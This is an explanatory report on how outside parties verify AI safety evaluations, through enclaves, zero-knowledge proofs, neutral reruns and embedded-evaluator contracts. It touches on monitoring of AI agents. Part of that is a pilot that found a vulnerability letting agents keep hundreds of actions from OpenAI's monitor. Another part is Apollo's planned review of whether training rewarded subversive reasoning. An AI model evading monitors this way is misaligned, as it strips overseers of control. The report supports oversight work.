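A safety test usually requires one party to trust the other with something valuable. If the evaluator sends its questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read them and may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer sends the weights to the evaluator instead, it risks losing control of the model. Three technical methods could let a verifier get its answer without either party seeing the other's secret.

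| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights from the developer and an encrypted test from the evaluator | A score, and a signed statement of which software ran | The chip maker, the software and the physical security of the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights that stay with the developer, and questions the verifier chooses | A score, and a proof that it is correct | The mathematics and the software that implements it |
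| Neutral computer | The developer's records of a job, with weights and data for the sampled parts | A match or a mismatch | The machine and the people guarding it |

Enclaves are the most mature of the three, and organisations have already used them to test a commercial model. Zero-knowledge proofs work for models much smaller than the leading ones. Neutral computers for AI are still mainly a proposal.

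### One evaluation inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data and is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading that data. The chip creates a key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for five-step audits that run safety tests inside an enclave.

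1. The enclave starts up from public software and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data for the enclave, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
2. The chip produces a hardware attestation, a signed statement that contains the public key and a hash of the software. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and the hash against the software they expected.
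3. The developer encrypts the weights for this enclave and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with its test questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. The enclave decrypts both uploads and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the rest of the system.
5. The enclave releases one overall score and a second attestation, which ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. Both go into a public log.

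Releasing only a score limits what can leak. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits of information, so even dishonest scoring code could reveal almost nothing about the weights in one audit. But the evaluator cannot read the model's answers either, so it may not notice that a test went wrong.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. They used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, they had to store its weights less precisely.

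| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary processor, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with an AI chip, neither using an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues think a production version on AI chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

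Compression is a problem for a safety test because the compressed copy may be less capable than the model the developer uses. The prototype can compress the model inside an enclave and produce an attestation that links the copy to the original. The attestation proves where the copy came from, but the original could still have a dangerous ability that the copy lost.

### Pilots with Anthropic and Google

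OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a first pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used substitutes for the real secrets. These were GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's private tests. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

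A researcher could write the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and data, and then both organisations had to read and approve it. Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model.

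The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without Google seeing their questions or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

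In AVERI's test, the model's answers left the enclave, not only a score. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, while Google could see neither questions nor answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This seems a sensible compromise. The evaluator can investigate a strange result, although the answers reveal more about the model than a single number would. The technical report does not give the model's scores.

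An enclave protects secrets only if the software inside it doesn't send them out. Ideally, all that software would be public, so anyone could rebuild it and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. But a developer doesn't want to publish the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party redact parts of its code. A program would first confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic, and none that could send data out of the enclave.

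The Gemini pilot did not fully meet this standard. Gemini depended on proprietary Google code that the team judged too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system, because building it required private signing keys. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation that the cloud was running the right software.

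The pilot probably protects well against test questions accidentally ending up in training data. This is a common problem. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. The protection would be much weaker if Google had wanted to deceive AVERI.

They put the enclave's computing overhead below 5 per cent, a figure that comes from Nvidia and that they did not measure in the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The pilot used a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal something about the model. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is still working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

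### Who holds the machine

Enclaves also require trust in the chip maker, which gives each chip a secret at the factory and certifies the key that the chip uses for attestations. If that secret leaks, or the maker mishandles its certification keys, a valid signature no longer proves that an attestation is genuine. Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated some hardware protections.

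An enclave in the developer's own data centre therefore protects better against a curious employee than against a developer determined to cheat. Such a developer could steal the evaluator's questions or return a false score. If the evaluator held the machine, the developer's weights would be at risk instead. A verification body could reduce both risks by placing the machine with a third party, under seals and cameras that both sides control. Even this might not be enough for rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* shares Harack's doubt that existing protections would withstand a well-resourced government.

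Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several chip makers, so that each party can rely on a maker it trusts. Faking all the results would also be harder than faking one. But every enclave would then hold the weights and questions, so a thief would need to break into only one to steal them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data. The developer runs the calculation on its own computers and produces a file that the verifier can use to confirm the result, so nobody has to trust the developer's chips.

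The method relies on checking a very large calculation at a random point. A language model's work consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that X × W = Y, where W contains secret weights. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, combines all the entries of Y into one number, using a randomly chosen z:

y₀ + y₁z + y₂z² + y₃z³ + …

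The developer also calculates this number directly from X and W. If any entry of Y is wrong, the two calculations give different polynomials in z. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree for at most d values of z, so if z has p possible values, a false claim passes with probability at most d/p. Since p typically has more than 70 digits, this probability is negligible. Cryptographic techniques let the developer prove that the two numbers agree without revealing the weights.

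#### Proving a test score

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies such proofs to test results. The auditor first chooses how to score the model and what range of scores is acceptable. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test text only afterwards. The developer runs the model on that text and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

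The developer sees the questions too late to adjust that model, but it could train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new questions each time. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret. And the proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a 13-billion-parameter model's score on 512 tokens, a few hundred words, would take 131 seconds on one AI chip, and that the auditor could check the proof in under half a second. This is the largest model for which they report a time. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimate a proving time of 41 to 59 seconds. They calculated these times by adding up the times for separate operations, without generating a complete proof. They timed the operations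 on made-up data and estimated some from measurements at other sizes.

A test of 1,000 questions at that length would take about 36 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model on one chip, though a developer could use many chips at once. The commitment, made once for each model, takes about two more minutes per billion parameters. If that rate held for Llama 3.1 405B, it would take about 15 hours. These delays seem tolerable for an important test with short questions but would be much harder to accept when testing an agent that works for days.

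Wang adapted a far larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but timed only some of its components. Proving one matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or about 57 hours, on a workstation. An AI chip can do the multiplication in well under a millisecond. About 95 per cent of the proving time was spent on the weights, and the developer can reuse that part of the proof for later questions. Wang expects a version for AI chips to be several orders of magnitude faster, and the method would need that speedup to be practical.

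Other researchers are looking for faster methods. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can share the work, but it gives proof sizes only for layers far narrower than those of leading models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer might accept it for occasional checks but probably not for thousands.

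#### Proving a training run

A proof about a finished model doesn't establish how the developer trained it. Proving a training run takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every step. The largest model in Liang and colleagues' comparison of such proofs is an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. An earlier system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step for that network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times as large as the network.

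No developer can currently use this method to prove that a frontier run stayed below 10^26 FLOP. To check compute reports, verifiers will have to rely on chip records and on repeating small parts of the run.

### Rerunning part of a job on a neutral computer

Repeating part of a training run requires the developer's actual weights, data and code. In the proposals by Shavit and by Baker and colleagues, the rerun takes place on a neutral computer that both sides trust. Inspectors from both sides could carry it out.

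1. They choose the machine together, examine it, disconnect it from outside networks and guard it jointly.
2. The developer hands over hashes that commit it to records of the whole job. The inspectors then pick short segments at random.
3. For each segment, the developer loads the weights from the start and end, the data in order, and the code. The machine checks these files against the hashes.
4. The machine repeats the segment and compares its final weights with the developer's.
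5. It displays only whether they match. Both sides then watch as someone wipes or destroys its storage.

Random sampling reduces the computation needed to check a developer's records. If the records are divided into 10,000 segments and 5 per cent of them are false, rerunning 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. A developer that falsified only a few segments would probably go undetected. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, rerunning 60 segments would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a week. That is less than 1 per cent of the original work, but the two sides would still have to build and guard a substantial data centre.

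Building a cluster that both sides trust is harder than paying for it. MIRI's report calls it "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the infrastructure states have yet to build. During the rerun, the cluster holds the most valuable parts of the developer's work in readable form.

#### Why honest runs disagree

Even when nobody cheats, two runs of the same job rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

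Large AI jobs divide their additions among many chips, and the order depends on the type and number of chips and sometimes on which chip finishes first. A neutral cluster with fewer chips would almost certainly add in a different order, which can change the results slightly. During training, each step starts from the weights that the last step produced, so small differences can grow. When a model writes text, a tiny difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

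Even these small differences would change a hash, so the inspectors have to compare the final weights directly and decide how large a difference to allow. Honest developers will fail if the limit is too strict, but a dishonest developer could make changes that look like rounding if it is too loose.

Short segments help because the differences have less time to grow. Developers could also force their chips to add numbers in a fixed order, though this would probably slow them down. Liang and colleagues cite research on making training repeatable enough to check. For written answers, inspectors can keep the text from diverging by feeding the recorded answer back into the model one word at a time and checking whether the model would plausibly have chosen each next word.

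### What nuclear inspectors do about rigged devices

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead could measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement might reveal the weapon's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The criteria included whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether it exceeded a set amount.

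The warhead's owner fears that the device will leak the measurement, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a green light whatever it measures. Each side has good reason to distrust a device the other built alone, so Britain and Norway designed one together. As a further safeguard, the two sides make several identical devices, and the inspector randomly chooses one to use on the warhead and another to take home and dismantle. The inspector takes home a different device because the owner is unlikely to give up one that has measured a real warhead.

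Inspectors could use the same approach for a neutral AI computer. They could buy more chips than they need, choose at random which to install and take others apart. The developer could insist that no storage leaves the building intact.

But an information barrier for warhead inspections can be very simple. Researchers have built a prototype around a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors, partly because a chip that old is unlikely to contain a back door meant for arms inspections. An H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors, too many for anyone to examine. The warhead device also checks only a few fixed properties of a physical object, whereas an AI evaluator needs new questions for each model and often has to read the answers. For AI, a green light would be most useful for confirming narrow claims, such as that a rerun matched the developer's declaration.

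### The choice of test and the existence of other models

A valid proof that a model scored 12 per cent on a biology test is of little use if the questions have nothing to do with making weapons. MIRI's report warns that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even with secure hardware. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking whether a developer followed a technical rule from deciding whether the rule achieves its purpose. If a compute limit is too high, a developer could prove that it complied and still have a dangerous model.

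Keeping a safety evaluation's questions secret makes the results harder to verify, because if only the evaluator has seen the questions, outsiders have to trust its claim that they were good. A verification body could ask independent experts to review the questions in confidence, or publish them once they are no longer in use.

A proof also covers only the model that the developer submitted. Schnabl and colleagues' design can extend the check to customers by running the public version of the model in an enclave too. Each answer would include an attestation that it came from the audited model, so the developer could not secretly substitute another. This would still not reveal an undeclared model that the developer used only internally.

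## Who controls what outside evaluators may publish

Technical proofs can settle only narrow claims, so most outside checking of AI developers still depends on people who read a company's records under contract. Their contracts also set how much they may disclose. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with several embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. A verification body would have to examine secrets in private and publish findings that outsiders can use. These agreements, though private, are the closest working example of that in AI.

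### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September in an essay that urged the industry to slow AI development. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", provided that they settle scope and access with the company before testing starts, that they disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that the company can protect sensitive information.

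Both companies promised more than evaluators usually got. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its public post. METR had more freedom in its spring report on four companies. Each company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the report. A company can protect its secrets by controlling only which facts are disclosed, and controlling the text also lets it soften the conclusions.

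A pilot at OpenAI that summer gave evaluators good access but few publication rights. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary could not be sure whether anything was missing.

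### The October negotiations

In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One source mentioned two possible safeguards, which were to have company employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

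The fear of leaks is reasonable, because the same few organisations evaluate most of the leading developers. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Thieves also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

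But both safeguards would make the evaluations worse. Employees may speak less frankly in front of a colleague who is there to observe. An exclusivity rule would make it harder to compare companies as METR did in the spring, and might leave some developers without a qualified evaluator.

Reuters also saw a contract containing language that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are common in technology contracts and do little harm when they apply to an ordinary supplier. But almost everything an embedded evaluator learns may count as confidential, so a consent clause could let the company veto the evidence in a report even if it never asks to edit the text.

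Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

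Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and the summer pilot did not follow the practice that OpenAI called standard. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible in talks with some evaluators, according to one person familiar with the matter.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers.

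1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
3. Evaluators in the third tier have access close to that of an employee, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

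METR was the only evaluator in the third tier at the time of the announcement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic was also working out terms with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

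It makes sense to give a new evaluator less access, since it hasn't yet shown that it can keep secrets. The case for requiring Anthropic's approval of its reports is weaker. Anthropic could protect its secrets with the redaction rules it uses in the second tier, whereas a right of approval also lets it block reports that contain no secrets. Approval is somewhat easier to justify for SecureBio, because a review of weapons risks may contain information that nobody should publish.

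The tiers may also give evaluators a reason to be lenient. SecureBio is writing about Anthropic, which said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic may not intend to reward a favorable review, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

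Anthropic excludes architecture because it worries about leaks through evaluators who may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators also keep their work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets with less burden than an exclusivity rule, and it left METR free to sign an agreement with OpenAI a month later.

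Evaluators can investigate many questions about risk by reading incident reports and questioning staff, with little need to know a model's architecture. The architecture would matter if a new design made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow, because several safety checks depend on reading that reasoning. It would also matter for checking training compute, because without the number of parameters METR could not do the model-based count and would have to rely on chip records. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercial secrets, so even a figure that METR had checked might not be published.

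Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says these include customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content.

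For example, METR might write that Anthropic had removed two paragraphs about architecture and that the second removal seemed unnecessary. Readers would then know roughly what the two disagreed about, and Anthropic would have to defend the redaction or put up with the criticism. This may discourage frivolous redactions, but no neutral party settles the dispute, so Anthropic's decision stands.

METR had published its own proposal the day before, on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly satisfy the request for openness, and METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Whether the terms allow timely publication is harder to judge, because Reuters didn't mention a deadline. Deadlines matter because developers release new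 models every few months, and a report delayed by six months of negotiation may describe a model the company no longer uses.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also calls for clear ways to escalate concerns, which could let METR dispute a redaction without going to the press.

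### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers from Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help debug them.

OpenAI says assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its list of what this can include: intermediate versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the responsible engineers. Each assessor gets only the items that fit its task. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite approach with METR, giving it general access with a few exclusions. An evaluator with general access is more likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to put in the agreement.

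The assessors also write for different readers. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to verification.

#### Apollo's two reports

Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewarded subversion, and another on safety tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Each will set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. Before starting work, Apollo negotiated the right to publish these scope limitations.

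OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rule against hiding bad news is welcome but hard to enforce. A damaging finding about an unreleased model will almost always rest on confidential records, so OpenAI could give a valid reason for redacting the evidence whatever its real motive. Apollo could do little more than point out that evidence is missing. METR has a firmer basis for objecting because it can argue that a passage fits none of the categories on Anthropic's list.

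#### Publishing what employees say

Apollo faces a stricter rule for information it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff. It can publish this information only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal written confirmation that the statement is true.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. If it finds a two-day gap in the monitoring records it is allowed to see, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it presumably cannot repeat what the engineer said.

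A rule like this makes sense because employees can be wrong or out of date, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for a fact that might otherwise be office gossip. But OpenAI may also have legal reasons to refuse. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", so it might hesitate to confirm another failure in writing, even a minor one.

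A request for attestation could also expose the employee, because OpenAI would learn that somebody had mentioned the monitor, and few people may have known about it. Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, which makes it even easier to guess who talked. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

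Employees are among the people most likely to reveal an undeclared training run or a falsified record, so these restrictions weaken the assessment where a verification body would need it most. Private interviews, which METR proposed, would protect sources better. An evaluator could still be required to corroborate an employee's claim before publishing it, without naming the employee to the company.

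### How the terms compare

The table compares the summer pilot with three of the autumn arrangements.

| | OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, third tier (METR) | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Monitoring code, documents, some technical staff | Material for a narrow investigation | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to four claims |
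| Exclusions | Devices could not leave the premises | Anything outside the investigation | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Unapproved staff, internal chat, material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Company approval | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Required | None | None for conclusions; attestation or independent proof for what staff say |
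| Redaction grounds | Sensitive information | Not needed, since Anthropic approves the report | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to disclose limits | No independent right to disclose redactions | Subject to approval | Yes, and to dispute redactions | Yes, including refused attestations |
| Funding | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Unclear |
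| Duration | Three weeks | One chapter of one report | Unclear | Four months |

Of these arrangements, METR's terms at Anthropic are the best for an evaluator that wants to publish. Apollo's terms are clearly better than the pilot's, mainly because Apollo can tell readers what it was not allowed to show them.

### Can an evaluator be independent of the company that lets it in?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank must accept the examiners its regulator sends, but a developer can pick evaluators it likes and decline to renew the others' contracts.

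Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack suggests how a developer can influence a text without needing a veto. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that they stood by their findings and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

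Some evidence also suggests that an evaluator can criticize a developer and keep its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed little risk from automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any other outside evaluator it announced. One example doesn't prove that evaluators can criticize developers without losing access, and a smaller group might not fare as well because METR is unusually well known.

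#### Money and other business

METR can afford to refuse payment for its risk assessments because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it also uses free model access from developers in its own research and engineering, so a company could hurt that work by withdrawing access.

According to Clubic, Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The ban on shares is easy to check, but operational independence is hard for any embedded evaluator to achieve because its work requires the company's systems.

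Faculty's connection to Accenture raises a different concern. A large consulting firm can earn far more from helping clients adopt AI than from evaluating models, and a harsh report could damage its relationship with a developer whose products it installs. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so independence and transparency are critical. Anthropic and Accenture could publish the value of their other business with each other to show that Faculty meets this standard.

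Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI is still a possible future buyer, so it is not an ideal company for Goodfire to assess independently.

#### Access short of the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, gave NPR two examples of how OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Slack messages might do the same, and they would also show what staff said before they knew an evaluator would read it.

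OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo likewise called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Mowshowitz accepts that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this and praises its choice of partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the promise.

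Anthropic has come much closer to what it promised, but six people can read only a limited amount. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests. He has seen small teams audit large organisations and find real problems only in the areas they had time to reach. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. His criticism would also apply to Apollo's team if it were trying to assess the whole company, but assessing four claims is a more realistic task for six people.

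### What evaluators have published so far

Soon after the embedded agreement, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings came out on 20 October, and the review of the section on risks from automated research came out on 5 November. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, so these reviews may continue that work and may provide little evidence of how the new redaction rules operate.

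METR and Redwood's summary of the summer pilot, published on 22 October, gives a better idea of what readers lose, although it falls under the older terms. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. There was a good security reason to withhold the details before the vulnerabilities were patched, since an attacker or an AI agent might have exploited them. That reason weakens once the patches work, and most of what remains hidden then has to be justified on grounds of commercial secrecy.

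Apollo's reports will take longer. Apollo did not say when its four-month pilot would start, but if it started when OpenAI signed the agreements, it will end in mid-March 2027. The reports should then show how much evidence OpenAI asked Apollo to remove and whether it refused any attestations.

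## How arms control and audit inspectors separate private deliberation from public findings

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on publication rules with each evaluator separately. Inspectors of weapons, nuclear plants, chemical factories and company accounts instead follow rules that a treaty or statute sets before anyone sees the evidence. These rules differ most in who can withhold a finding from the public.

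### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. The two governments set up a joint commission to discuss suspected violations.

Under its nine short regulations, the Standing Consultative Commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both the American and Soviet commissioners expressly consented. Each commissioner led one side's component, and the two took turns presiding. Each side could bring whatever advisers it thought necessary. Either commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's remit and could write to the other between sessions.

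The commission had no neutral members or inspectors. Each country gathered its own evidence with satellites and other "national technical means", and the treaty forbade each to obstruct the other's. A government could therefore publish its own satellite evidence, even though what the delegations told each other was secret.

Both governments tightly restricted access to the record. The minutes of one meeting, *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), stayed secret until December 2003. American legislators could learn somewhat more than the public. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979, the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, submitted both an unclassified and a classified statement.

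The arrangement seems to have worked well at first. According to the official American commentary on the ABM Treaty, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned in the early years either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation. But the US government was defending its own treaty, and outsiders could not check its account against the private record.

#### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

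The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inside the country might also guide interceptors towards incoming missiles. In July 1983 American intelligence detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 450 miles from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

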